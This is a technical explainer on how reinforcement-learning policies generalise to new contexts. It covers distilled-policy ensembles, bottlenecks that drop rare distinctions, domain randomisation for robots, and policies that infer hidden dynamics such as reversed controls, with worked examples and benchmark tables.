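Policy distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an already trained policy, the teacher. The student sometimes plays new levels better than the teacher. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) studied why this happens, and whether averaging several students helps further, in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*.

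All the students learn to match the teacher on the training data. They start from different random weights, so they disagree elsewhere, and averaging their outputs cancels some of the disagreement. For N students and certain symmetrical tasks, Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

shortfall in test return ≤ K · (κ·C₁ + C₂/√N).

K, C₁ and C₂ do not depend on N, and κ measures how far the test contexts can be from the nearest training context. Adding students shrinks the second term but does not change the first.

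They illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that reaches for a goal. The arm's shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around the goal, and the training contexts are evenly spaced positions on that circle. If a test position can be at most an angle θ from the nearest training position, then κ = 2 sin(θ/2).

| Training positions | Students | κ | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.39 |
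| 4 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.39 | 1.11 |

The training return was about 1.17 in every case, so it did not reflect these differences. One student trained on eight positions did better than 100 students trained on four.

More varied data from the same contexts also helped. In a harder version of the task, with a different arm pose in each training context, adding runs from random starting poses raised the test return from 0.39 to 0.49. In a four-room grid world, which breaks most of the theorem's assumptions, ten students trained on varied states did significantly better in new layouts than their teacher. Collecting the extra data took about 12% as many steps as training the teacher.

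The theorem assumes that the best action stays the same when the scene rotates. If a new context required a different action, the students could only copy the teacher's old behaviour, and averaging the students would make the mistake more consistent.

### The price of a rare distinction

A bottleneck can discard a cue that the policy needs if the cue seldom matters. Imagine that context A occurs in 95% of episodes and context B in 5%, and that B needs the other action. The policy can see which context it is in. A correct action earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A policy that ignores the context always takes A's action and earns 0.95 on average. A policy that uses the context earns 1, but its encoding must carry

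−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286 bits.

If training subtracts β for each bit of context information the policy uses, a policy that uses the context scores 1 − 0.286β. A policy that ignores the context scores 0.95, which is higher once β exceeds 0.05/0.286, or about 0.175. This second policy fails every time B occurs, but its average return is still 95% of the maximum.

A real bottleneck can also keep part of the distinction. The policy with the best trade-off acts correctly in 98% of B episodes when the penalty is 0.1 per bit, 64% at 0.175 and 41% at 0.2. Above about 0.235, it ignores B.

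Weight decay can discourage the use of rare contexts even more than a penalty on information does. If B occurs in only 0.1% of episodes, using the context adds 0.001 to the return, but it also takes only 0.011 bits, so the break-even penalty per bit falls only by half, to about 0.088. With weight decay, a weight that separates A from B incurs the same penalty however rarely B occurs, so making B fifty times rarer makes the largest λ at which using the context is worthwhile fifty times smaller.

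When a penalty suppresses a rare but necessary distinction, the designer can weaken the penalty, show B more often in training or increase the reward for handling B correctly. Average return is a poor guide to whether any of these changes is needed, so the designer should measure performance in B separately.

### Simple rules and missing behaviour

A preference for simplicity can also help in rare contexts. Suppose B is a heavy load and the right behaviour is to push in proportion to weight. One rule covers light and heavy loads, while a memorised list needs an entry for each. A preference for simplicity favours the rule, just as weight decay favoured the pit over 200 separate backgrounds, and the rule may also be right for loads that never appeared in training. Simplicity helps less in the 5% example because B is an exception that the policy has to store separately.

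*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) offers some support from small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Several rules fitted the training data but gave different answers on new kinds of input. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 one-layer networks learned a rule based on the first symbol, which was right only about 55% of the time on the new inputs. With weight decay, every one-layer network learned a rule based on equal counts. Two-layer networks tended to learn a third rule, based on nesting, so which rule counts as simple depends partly on the network. These networks were not policies, and the result does not show that the simplest rule is usually right.

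No penalty can make up for training that never required a behaviour. If B never occurs in training, policies that would handle it differently earn the same return, as in the red-lamp example. With no penalty, they score equally, and a stronger penalty favours whichever is simpler, often the policy that treats B like A. For instance, a CoinRun agent that has always found the coin at the right-hand end has had no reason to learn to look elsewhere. Igl and colleagues distinguish between learning better features from images and acting well when the rules are uncertain. Their method addresses only the features, and they acknowledge that compression does not guarantee robustness when the data change.

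## Domain randomisation against changes of physics

A regularised policy cannot learn how to carry a heavy load if every load in training was light. Domain randomisation adds the missing loads by changing the simulator. Data augmentation can recolour a stored picture of a robot on a dry floor, but it can't show how the robot would have moved with a heavier load or on ice. The simulator has to run the episode again with the changed load or friction.

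### Sampling the simulator

Before each episode, the training program draws a context c from a distribution p(c) that an engineer has chosen. The context might consist of the robot's mass, the friction of the floor, the strength of the motors and the delay before a command takes effect. The program sets the simulator to these values, runs the policy and uses the outcome to update it. The policy usually doesn't receive c. Training maximises

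J(π) = E[R(π, c)], with c drawn from p(c),

where R(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in context c.

Engineers usually choose a range around the best available estimate of each value. *SwingBot* (2026), about a humanoid robot that swings by its arms, varies the mass of the robot's base between 85% and 115% of normal and joint friction between 30% and 200%. It also delays actions by up to five time steps and observations by up to three. *M3imic* (2026), which trains a humanoid to copy movements, varies the friction coefficient from 0.1 to 1.6, roughly from ice to rubber, and pushes the robot at up to half a metre per second.

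*GzDRL* (2026) compared training with and without randomisation on a simulated drone balancing a pendulum. One policy trained with fixed physics. For the other, the program changed the mass, inertia and motor response times by up to 10% each, every ten episodes. The randomised policy scored slightly lower than the fixed policy during training (398 against 428), but higher over 1,000 test episodes with randomised physics (643 against 440). Although scores varied widely between episodes and the test took place in simulation, the difference is large for such small changes in the physics.

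There is little theory on how well a randomised policy will work on a real machine. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which uses randomisation to balance a pole on a cart, notes that all known bounds on the loss seem to require a finite set of actions. A motor that accepts any force within a range has infinitely many actions.

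### Averages, worst cases and caution

A policy that maximises average return can still do badly in rare contexts. Suppose a walking robot must use one of two gaits on all floors. The fast gait earns a return of 10 on a dry floor and 0 on ice, where the robot falls. The slow gait earns 6 on both. If 5% of the training floors are icy, the fast gait averages 9.5, so training favours it even though the robot falls on every icy floor.

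Worst-case training maximises the return in the least favourable context:

max over π of [min over c of R(π, c)].

By this measure the slow gait wins by 6 to 0, however rare ice is.

EPOpt (Rajeswaran et al., 2016) lies between the two. It samples many contexts and trains only on the fraction ε in which the policy does worst. In the example with 5% ice, if ε is 10%, half of the episodes used for training are icy. The fast gait then scores 5, and the slow gait scores higher. If ε is 20%, the fast gait scores 7.5 and beats the slow gait. RARL (Pinto et al., 2017) trains a second network as an adversary that applies forces to the robot and gets more reward when the robot does worse. The policy therefore trains against disturbances that target its current weaknesses.

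These methods protect against rare failures, but the engineer still has to decide which conditions to include in training. If one of the floors is so slippery that no gait can cross it, every policy has a worst-case score of 0, so strict worst-case training cannot favour a good policy over a bad one.

Wide randomisation ranges can make a policy cautious even when training maximises the average return. If an engineer is unsure about the floor and makes half the training floors icy, the fast gait averages 5, less than the slow gait, so the robot learns to walk slowly everywhere. If the real floor is always dry, it earns 40% less return than it could have.

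Wide ranges also slow learning. The policy has to practise in more kinds of context, and an update that helps on ice may undo one that helped on a dry floor. Early in training, the hardest contexts may give no reward, so the policy learns little from them. One remedy is to measure the real system and choose the ranges to match. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes SimOpt, a method that uses trials on the real robot to adjust the distribution of simulators.

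### A hockey puck and a Rubik's cube

Two OpenAI projects did much to establish randomised physics as a way to train real robots. In the first, presented in 2018, a robot arm learned in simulation to push a hockey puck to a target on a table. According to OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation*, the simulator randomised 95 properties, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction and damping of the puck, the height of the table and the time between actions. Without further training, the policy then worked about as well on a real arm as it had in simulation.

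The policy was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries information from one time step to the next. OpenAI reports that feed-forward networks, which have no such memory, failed at the task. An LSTM can compare its recent pushes with how the puck moved, and can push harder if the puck has been stopping short.

In the later project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn the faces of the cube. They also trained their policy only in simulation, but set the ranges automatically. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single simulator set to values measured on the real system, then widens or narrows each range according to how well the policy performs at the edges of that range.

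Suppose the cube's friction starts at exactly 1. The program widens the range to between 0.9 and 1.1, and regularly tests the policy at each end. If the policy does well at 1.1, the upper limit moves to 1.2. If it does badly, the limit moves back. The training contexts therefore become harder only as the policy improves, which avoids much of the slow start that wide ranges cause. *Physical AI* notes that the method can widen only the ranges of properties that an engineer has already chosen to vary. For example, the program will never add a loose finger joint if the engineer did not include one.

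OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube* gives a success rate of 60% for scrambles that took 15 face rotations to undo, and 20% for the hardest scrambles, which took 26. Even a low failure rate per rotation makes a long sequence likely to fail. A hand that completed each rotation 94% of the time would finish 26 in a row only 20% of the time.

This policy had memory too, and Akkaya and colleagues report clear signs of "emergent meta-learning", meaning that it had learned during training how to adapt during an episode. The two projects are therefore good evidence for training a policy with memory on randomised physics, but not that one fixed response suits every puck or every cube. The failure of the feed-forward networks suggests that one fixed response does not suit every puck.

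### Robot arms that learn from camera images

Recent projects often combine randomisation with careful measurement. Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, trained a robot arm to lift a cube, push a T-shaped block onto a mark, and insert a peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance. They recorded how the real arm responded to oscillating commands, then adjusted the simulated joints until they moved the same way. They randomised what they could not determine as accurately, including the objects' friction, the lighting, the textures and the camera's exact position.

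The DRIFT method trains a policy directly on camera images and rewards. The usual alternative first trains a teacher policy with information available only in simulation, such as the exact position and speed of each object. It then trains a student policy to copy the teacher's actions using only camera images and the arm's joint readings.

Copying can go wrong when the teacher acts on something the student cannot see. In the earlier pushing example, suppose the hidden strength b is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8. A teacher that knows b pushes by −5 in the first case and −0.56 in the second. A student that cannot tell the cases apart, and tries to match the teacher as closely as possible on average, pushes by −2.78. Its expected cost is 8.1, much worse than the cost of 1 for leaving the object alone. A student that learned to minimise the expected cost directly would push by −0.61, with an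 expected cost of 0.39.

Marangola and colleagues gave both methods the same network design and amount of computing. The table shows success rates for policies that used a pretrained vision network unchanged.

| Task | DRIFT, simulation → real arm | Copying a teacher, simulation → real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 99.7% → 100% | 96.4% → 100% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 99.3% → 76.7% | 93.6% → 30.0% |
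| Insert a peg | 82.3% → 66.7% | 78.5% → 23.3% |

Averaged over the three tasks, DRIFT's success rate on the real arm was 58.8% higher than the student's in relative terms. This difference was hard to predict from the results in simulation. In further tests with the block and the peg, DRIFT's average success rate was 8.6% higher than the student's when the simulator stayed within the training conditions. Marangola and colleagues then made objects up to four times heavier and 1.2 times larger, moved the starting positions and goals, altered the camera's view, and pushed the gripper with a force of 80 newtons. The student lost about 42% of its success rate and DRIFT about 14%, so DRIFT's success rate was then 61% higher than the student's.

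The team was testing its own method, with 20 or 30 real trials per policy, and the table gives each method's best training run on the real arm. The differences on the two harder tasks are still too large to be explained by chance in the trials alone. But the experiment compares two ways of training a policy and does not measure how much randomisation contributed to either. The shifted tests also mix changed physics with changed views and positions.

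In another experiment, they replaced DRIFT's vision network with each of two other pretrained ones. Success at inserting the peg fell from 82% to about 73% in simulation, but on the real arm it fell from 67% to 10% with one replacement and 3% with the other. A policy can therefore fail on a real robot because of its visual input, no matter how well the simulator's physics matches reality. *Physical AI* recommends that researchers report the effects of changed observations, changed dynamics and changed motors separately.

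### The Actuator Inversion Benchmark

Benad and colleagues built a benchmark that separates physical changes that one policy can handle from those that require different behaviour. It has 14 main tasks, each with two properties that vary between episodes. In five tasks, both properties are ordinary physical quantities, such as mass and friction, and the contexts largely overlap. In eight others, one property either reverses the controls or swaps two control channels. In the last task, called ODE, the agent must keep a number near zero while two coefficients determine the effect of its actions. The coefficients vary continuously, but the right direction to push changes when the first crosses zero, so Benad and colleagues count this task as weakly non-overlapping.

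For each task, Benad and colleagues drew 20 contexts for training and 40 new ones for testing, half from the same ranges and half from outside them. In one task, the agent moves a point mass to a goal. The mass is between 0.5 and 1.5 in training, and between 0.1 and 0.5 or between 1.5 and 2 in the outside test. The controls are either normal or reversed in all three sets, so neither test includes a control setting that was absent from training. The researchers trained each method with ten random seeds and ran ten episodes in every context. To combine tasks, they scaled the returns so that 0 and 1 stood for fixed low and high values, then took the interquartile mean.

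The domain randomisation baseline in Benad and colleagues' comparison is a memoryless policy that receives only the current state. Concat also receives the true context as an input. DA, from Beukman and colleagues, uses the true context to generate some of the policy's weights. Amago has memory. The four methods whose names begin with DMA infer the context from recent experience, and Benad and colleagues propose one of these, DMA*-SH.

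| Method | Overlapping, all contexts | Non-overlapping, all contexts | Overlapping, outside the range | Non-overlapping, outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Concat | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| DA | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Amago | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| DMA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| DMA-Pearl | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
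| DMA* | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| DMA*-SH | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

On overlapping contexts, randomisation and Concat scored the same, so knowing the context gave Concat no overall advantage. On non-overlapping contexts, randomisation scored 0.41 and Concat 0.74.

The "all contexts" columns include the training contexts, so they do not measure zero-shot generalisation alone. On non-overlapping tasks, randomisation scored 0.44 in both the training contexts and new contexts within the range. Its generalisation gap was zero, but it was failing even in the contexts it had trained on. On overlapping tasks, it scored 0.79 in both sets. Every method did worse outside the range, on both kinds of task.

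The next table gives the average return in each task over all three sets of contexts. The first nine rows are the non-overlapping tasks.

| Task | What varied | High value for scaling | Randomisation | Concat | Amago | DMA*-SH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Mass; reversed controls | 100 | 16 | 72 | 61 | 76 |
| Point mass | Mass; swapped controls | 100 | 50 | 73 | 72 | 75 |
| ODE | Two coefficients | 200 | 63 | 162 | 168 | 179 |
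| Pole on a cart | Pole length; reversed controls | 1,000 | 644 | 863 | 639 | 967 |
| Running cheetah | Leg length; reversed controls | 1,000 | 281 | 385 | 414 | 408 |
| Reaching arm, easy | Arm length; reversed controls | 1,000 | 564 | 890 | 914 | 898 |
| Reaching arm, easy | Arm length; swapped controls | 1,000 | 659 | 883 | 862 | 903 |
| Reaching arm, hard | Arm length; reversed controls | 1,000 | 266 | 683 | 853 | 805 |
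| Reaching arm, hard | Arm length; swapped controls | 1,000 | 328 | 712 | 739 | 840 |
| Point mass | Mass; friction | 100 | 69 | 65 | 79 | 77 |
| Ball in a cup | Tendon length; gravity | 1,000 | 862 | 924 | 651 | 890 |
| Walker | Motor strength; gravity | 1,000 | 798 | 783 | 753 | 806 |
| Walker, Gymnasium version | Motor strength; gravity | 5,000 | 2,811 | 2,701 | 3,924 | 3,258 |
| Hopper | Motor strength; gravity | 3,800 | 2,377 | 2,521 | 2,501 | 2,563 |

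Randomisation alone was enough in Walker, where it scored 798, slightly more than Concat. DMA*-SH's small lead is within the margin of error. The contrast is clearest for the point mass, which appears with two kinds of context. Randomisation scored 69 when friction varied and 16 when the controls could be reversed.

An average score can also combine high scores under one wiring with low scores under the other. On the pole task, randomisation averaged 644, with scores of roughly 780 to 825 under one wiring and 265 to 540 under the other. With the point mass, it scored between 20 and 47 under one wiring and almost nothing under the other. A policy that reaches the goal under one wiring earns more reward than one that hesitates under both, so training may produce a policy that suits whichever wiring is more common in the 20 sampled contexts or easier to learn first.

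Memory did not always help. Amago did no better than randomisation on the pole task and much worse with the ball in a cup, although its network was much larger than the other methods' networks. Knowing the true context was not always enough either. In ODE, the score of Concat, which is given the true context, fell from 180 in training to 126 outside the training range.

The study is a preprint in which Benad and colleagues test their own method, DMA*-SH, on a benchmark they designed. They report that it beat randomisation by 58.1% outside the training range. This figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks, since the lead was 97% on non-overlapping tasks and 7% on overlapping ones. The comparison between randomisation and Concat is less open to bias, because neither is their own method and they used standard settings for both. But their randomisation is more limited than usual, because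 it trains in 20 fixed contexts instead of drawing a new one for each episode.

### Why more variation does not resolve a conflict

The policy scored as well in new contexts within the range as in the 20 it trained in, so memorisation was not the problem. Drawing more contexts would remedy memorisation, but it does not help when no single response works in all of them, as in the example with b = ±1.

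A wider range doesn't help either. The table shows what happens in the pushing example as the engineer widens the range of b from small variations in strength to a range that includes reversed controls.

| b drawn evenly from | Best single push | Cost when b = 1 | Cost when b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | −0.99 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| 0 to 2 | −0.75 | 0.06 | 3.06 |
| −1 to 3 | −0.43 | 0.33 | 2.04 |
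| −3 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Widening the range makes the policy worse with normal controls and less bad with reversed ones, until it stops pushing. It never does well in both cases. In the third row, it still does worse with reversed controls than if it had left the object alone.

With worst-case training, not pushing becomes the best choice even sooner, because any push makes the cost exceed 1 in some context once the range includes both positive and negative values of b. Automatic domain randomisation, starting at b = 1, would lower the bottom of the range step by step towards 0, where pushing has no effect and no policy can succeed. If the test at the edge of the range requires any real progress, the range stops short of 0 and training never includes reversed controls.

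*Physical AI* assigns changes of appearance to augmentation and randomisation, and changes in hidden dynamics to policies that receive or estimate the current conditions. This division is too strict for small physical changes, since the drone in *GzDRL* and the simulated walker both coped with changed physics through randomisation. Whether randomisation is enough depends on how much the best actions in the different contexts conflict.

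Randomisation can still be useful when they do conflict, if the policy has memory. Randomised training gives such a policy the examples it needs to tell the contexts apart, whereas a memoryless policy learns only a poor compromise.

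## Policies that infer the context and switch behaviour

A policy trained with both normal and reversed controls still needs some sign of which controls are active before it can choose the right push. Sometimes an outside source can provide the context. For example, a warehouse system may record the weight of every load and could pass it to the robot. Otherwise, the robot has to infer the context from what happens when it moves.

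### Giving the policy the context

The usual method is concatenation, which appends the context to the state. A network that balances a pole using four numbers, including the pole's angle and speed, gets a fifth number for the pole's length and treats it like any other input. Beukman and colleagues compared this with three designs that process the context separately:

- cGate encodes the state as φ(s) and the context as g(c), then multiplies the two lists number by number. This is a form of gating, in which the context can switch a feature off by multiplying it by 0 or reverse it by multiplying it by −1.
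- FLAP computes features φ(s) that all tasks share, and chooses the action Wφ(s) + b. Each training task has its own W and b, and in a new task a second network supplies them.
- The Decision Adapter, which Beukman and colleagues designed, inserts a small network A between two layers of the policy. A hypernetwork H, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, generates A's weights from the context.

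If x is the output of the layer before the adapter, the next layer receives

x + A(x; H(c)).

The context therefore changes how the policy processes the state, instead of being one more number to process. The Decision Adapter can learn to do exactly what cGate does, and can also combine features in ways cGate cannot.

Beukman and colleagues tested the designs, all with roughly the same number of adjustable weights, on the earlier task in which the context multiplies a point's velocity. Training included both positive and negative contexts. The Decision Adapter learned quickly and had the best average reward. Most of the designs did well in the training contexts, and the Decision Adapter did best outside the training range. When a second coefficient also varied, concatenation came second and FLAP did poorly.

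The Adapter also coped much better with irrelevant inputs. In the pole-balancing test described earlier, it still did much better with 100 irrelevant inputs than concatenation with 20. cGate's performance fell sharply, as concatenation's did. The results were similar for a simulated four-legged robot, and for pole balancing when the irrelevant inputs varied a little from episode to episode.

Part of the damage probably occurs because the irrelevant inputs were always 1 in training. Each one therefore acted like a bias, the constant that each unit of a network adds to its weighted inputs. Training changes the weight on such an input by the same amount as it changes the bias. With 20 such inputs, their weights hold 20/21, or 95%, of the constant that training has added, and setting the inputs to 0 in the test removes that share. The Adapter's hypernetwork has the same weakness, but the policy's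 main layers never receive the irrelevant inputs.

The Adapter's advantage depends on an accurate context. When Beukman and colleagues added noise to the context, the Adapter performed worse, though still about as well as concatenation. The Adapter also overfitted when the training contexts were too alike.

### When knowing the context helps

CARL is a library of familiar simulated tasks with adjustable contexts, such as gravity, friction and limb length. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare agents that had the context appended to their observations with agents that did not receive it.

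Whether giving agents the context helped depended on the task. For a simulated walker in surroundings whose viscosity ranged from 1 to 2.5 times normal, agents that received the viscosity learned faster and more steadily, and they reached a higher return. For a pendulum of varying length, receiving the length made no meaningful difference on average. Agents that received it did better at some new lengths, but agents without it did far better at others.

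In a pole-balancing task where both gravity and pole length varied, agents that were not given these values as context did much better than agents that were. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of gravity and length cancel out, so a policy needs neither value. That would explain why the context was unnecessary, but not why agents did worse with it. The extra inputs may have given those agents more ways to overfit. Neither kind of agent was reliable in new combinations of familiar values.

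They report that most CARL tasks benefited from the added context. Appending every available measurement is still a poor default. A measurement is most likely to help if the right action depends on it and it varies enough across training contexts for the policy to learn how.

### Estimating the context from recent movement

A robot that walks off a pavement onto grass usually cannot look up the new friction. Rapid Motor Adaptation (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021, *RMA*) lets a four-legged robot estimate such conditions as it walks. Training has two stages, both in simulation.

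In the first stage, the policy has privileged information, meaning values that the simulator can supply but a real robot could not measure. Write e for these values, such as the friction and the payload. An encoder μ compresses them into a shorter list z, and the base policy π chooses an action from z and the robot's current state x:

z = μ(e), a = π(x, z).

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the base policy together, so z comes to hold whatever about the physics is useful for choosing actions.

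The second stage trains an adaptation module to estimate z from a short history of states and actions, without access to e. The simulator still supplies the true z, so training can reduce the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the module's estimate. The episodes for this stage should come from a robot that acts on ẑ, because a robot that always acted on the true z would never produce the stumbles that follow a bad estimate. On the real robot, the policy uses ẑ in place of z, and the weights of both networks stay fixed.

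Estimating z is easier than estimating every physical value. In the pushing example, suppose the effect of a push, b, equals the motor's strength divided by the load's weight. A strong motor with a heavy load can have the same b as a weak motor with a light one. The policy couldn't tell these cases apart from any series of pushes, but it doesn't need to, because the right push is the same in both.

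Kumar and colleagues ran one policy on a real A1 robot without calibrating the simulator or training the policy further. They report that the robot crossed rocky, slippery and soft ground, long vegetation, pebbles, stairs and sand.

A drawback of training the base policy with the true z is that the policy never has to discover z for itself. Suppose b is +1 or −1 and z = b, so the right push from position s is −z·s. Before the object has moved, both values are equally likely, so the estimate with the smallest squared error is 0, a value the base policy never received in training. If the policy applies the same formula, it doesn't push, the object stays still, and the next estimate is 0 again. A walking robot is less likely to get stuck because every step gives it information about the ground.

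### Learning to test and adapt together

A recurrent agent can learn to make the test push itself. It keeps a list of numbers h, its memory, and updates it at every step:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, s_t, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}).

The agent chooses its action from h_t. Reinforcement learning adjusts F and the rest of the network to raise the return of whole episodes. A small early push that reveals b can therefore become part of the policy if it leads to more reward later. During a test, the weights stay fixed and only h changes. Researchers call this in-context adaptation, and *AMAGO* (2023) introduced a general-purpose algorithm for it. The Amago agent that did far better than memoryless domain randomisation on the non-overlapping contexts of the Actuator Inversion Benchmark is a later version of this algorithm.

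The drawback is that the network has to learn from reward both to recognise the context and to respond to it. Remembering which way the object moved doesn't increase reward until the policy can use that memory, and the policy can't learn to use it until the memory is reliable.

Ndir and colleagues use a separate encoder to recognise the context but still train it together with the policy. Before each action, their training program samples stored transitions (state, action and next state) from the same context. The encoder turns them into a short list of numbers, which the policy receives along with the current state. If the program has no transitions from that context yet, it fills the list with zeros.

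### Learning the context by predicting motion

DMA*-SH, the method that Benad and colleagues proposed, learns to recognise the context without using reward at all. It works as follows:

1. The program keeps a window of the most recent transitions. Each one records the state, the action and the resulting change in the state.
2. An encoder compresses the window into a list z of eight numbers.
3. A hypernetwork turns z into ω, the weights of a small adapter.
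4. A prediction network containing this adapter predicts the next change in the state. Training adjusts the encoder, the hypernetwork and the prediction network to reduce the squared error.
5. The policy and the network that estimates its return use the same ω in adapters of their own. Training them on reward does not change the encoder or the hypernetwork.

Prediction provides feedback at every step, even when the agent earns no reward. It also forces the encoder to distinguish contexts in which the same action has different effects. If the controls are reversed, for example, the prediction network can be accurate only if ω reverses the effect of the action. The policy then receives weights that already distinguish normal from reversed controls.

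Benad and colleagues also tried giving the prediction network, the policy and the return estimator separate hypernetworks. These agents learned more slowly and earned less reward than agents with one shared hypernetwork. Sharing also reduces computation, since DMA*-SH trained 43.5% faster than the Decision Adapter, but it was 79.2% slower than a plain version that appends z to the state.

DMA*-SH earned higher returns than the simpler versions, even though its z held less information about the true context. In the point-mass task, z separated the two wirings but partly merged different masses. That suits the task, because one policy can handle a range of masses but not both wirings.

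To explain the higher returns, Benad and colleagues prove that the noise in the policy's training updates is at most a constant plus a multiple of the spread of z. A smaller spread is not always better, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the noise, and the spread includes the distance between the two wirings, which the policy needs. Still, the theorem suggests why merging the masses could make learning steadier.

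### Why multiplying suits reversed controls

In the pushing example with b = ±1, the right push is −b·s. The context multiplies the state, so it changes which way the policy should respond to the object's position. A linear policy with b appended to its input computes

a = w·s + v·b + d,

where w, v and d are fixed. Changing b adds the same amount to the push at every position. It can't turn "push left when the object is on the right" into "push right when the object is on the right".

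A network with nonlinear units can do better. Most policies use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For positions between −1 and 1, two such units are enough to compute

a = |s − b| − 1,

which gives exactly −s when b = 1 and exactly s when b = −1. The trouble starts when the policy has only an estimate of b. The table shows what happens when the object is at −0.2 and b is really 1, so that the right push is 0.2.

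| Estimate of b | Push if the estimate multiplies the state | Push from the two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.70 |
| −1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

When the estimate is 0.5, multiplication pushes in the right direction but too weakly, while the two-unit network pushes the wrong way. A larger network could avoid this by switching sharply between the two responses at 0. It would then push correctly at 0.5, but a small error near 0 would reverse the push completely. If the estimate has the wrong sign, every design pushes the wrong way.

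Benad and colleagues prove that no ReLU network with the context appended to its input can compute the product of state s and context z exactly over a continuous range, because the network's output is made of flat pieces and the surface s·z is curved. A network whose weights depend on the context can compute the product exactly. The theorem rules out only exact representation, and a large enough ReLU network can approximate the product arbitrarily closely. In practice, the question is whether training finds a good approximation that also tolerates errors in z.

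On the benchmark's non-overlapping contexts, DMA*-SH scored only 0.05 higher than a version that has the same type of encoder but appends z, which suggests a modest benefit. Both scored far higher than domain randomisation, so most of the improvement over domain randomisation came from having an estimate of the context.

Some earlier methods add a penalty that pulls z towards a single bell curve centred on 0. Benad and colleagues argue that this suits a context like mass but not reversed controls, because 0 lies between normal and reversed and represents neither. Their scores give this argument little support, since adding such a penalty to the plain version barely changed its score on non-overlapping contexts.

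### Calculating contexts that training never visited

All these methods learn from several different training contexts, which can be expensive to build if each one is a new physical robot. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) start from a single training context and calculate what would have happened in nearby ones.

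Their method, context sample enhancement (CSE), needs to know how the next state and the reward change as the context changes. For a machine with known equations of motion, these rates of change are derivatives that a program can compute. Suppose an agent in context c₀ took action a in state s, earned r and reached s′. For a context that differs by Δc, CSE replaces the outcome with

s̄′ = s′ + (∂T/∂c)·Δc

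r̄ = r + (∂R/∂c)·Δc + (∂R/∂s′)·(∂T/∂c)·Δc,

where T gives the next state and R the reward. The middle term in the second line covers a change in the reward rule, and the last term covers the effect of reaching a different state. The policy receives the context as an input and trains on these altered transitions, much as it would train on altered pictures in data augmentation.

In the pushing example, suppose training uses only b = 1 and the reward is −s′². A push of −1 from position 1 moves the object to 0, for a reward of 0. For b = 1.2, CSE correctly calculates that the object would stop at −0.2, but it estimates the reward as 0 instead of −0.04 because the reward curve is flat at the target. For b = −1, CSE still gets the position right, at 2, but again estimates the reward as 0, when the true value is −4. A change in b that is ten times as large therefore produces a reward error a hundred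 times as large.

Chapman and colleagues prove a similar general result. For a fixed policy, the error in the estimated return is at most proportional to the square of the distance from the training context. The proof requires smooth dynamics, smooth rewards and a sufficiently small discount factor. If differences between states neither grow nor shrink over a step, and the policy's action changes as fast as the state, the discount factor must be below 0.5. A reward ten steps away would then count for less than a thousandth of its value. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for long tasks.

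Chapman and colleagues compared CSE with ordinary training in one context and with local domain randomisation, which trains in real nearby contexts. They trained ten policies for each method.

| Task | What varied | Result for CSE |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a point in a plane | Drift and the rewarded direction | About as good as local randomisation, and much better than ordinary training |
| Pendulum with a goal | Gravity and goal torque | Better than ordinary training, and much better than local randomisation at some goal torques |
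| Running cheetah | Target speed | Better than ordinary training at most speeds, but worse above 2.6 |
| Four-legged robot | Target direction | About as good as local randomisation in most directions, and worse in some |

In the last two tasks, the context changes the reward but not the physics, so the evidence that CSE copes with changed physics comes from the simpler tasks. Chapman and colleagues also assume that the policy can observe the context exactly, and CSE applies only when each action has a single possible outcome. CSE can't handle a wiring fault that is either present or absent, because it uses a derivative, which requires the context to change gradually.

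### The cost of finding out

Discovering a hidden context takes longer when movement is noisy. In the pushing example with b = ±1, suppose random jitter with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves the object at each step. An agent that judges b by the direction of movement is wrong 42% of the time after one push of size 0.1. After 100 such pushes, it is wrong about 2% of the time if it judges by the total movement. A single push of size 1 is just as informative, but it moves the object well away from the target if the controls are reversed.

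How serious a mistake is depends on the context. A robot that slightly misjudges the weight of a load pushes a little too hard or too gently, but one that misjudges the wiring does the opposite of what it should. Benad and colleagues describe even tiny inference errors about the wiring as catastrophic, although the evidence for the correct wiring is usually strong.

A method that uses only recent transitions can also lose its evidence about b after the agent succeeds, because the agent stops pushing once the object is at the target. If something then knocks the object away, the agent has to identify the controls again. A longer window of transitions would help here, but it would hurt a robot that has just stepped from concrete onto sand, because most of its evidence would be about concrete. A recurrent network can in principle learn what to keep and what to discard, if its training episodes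 include such changes.

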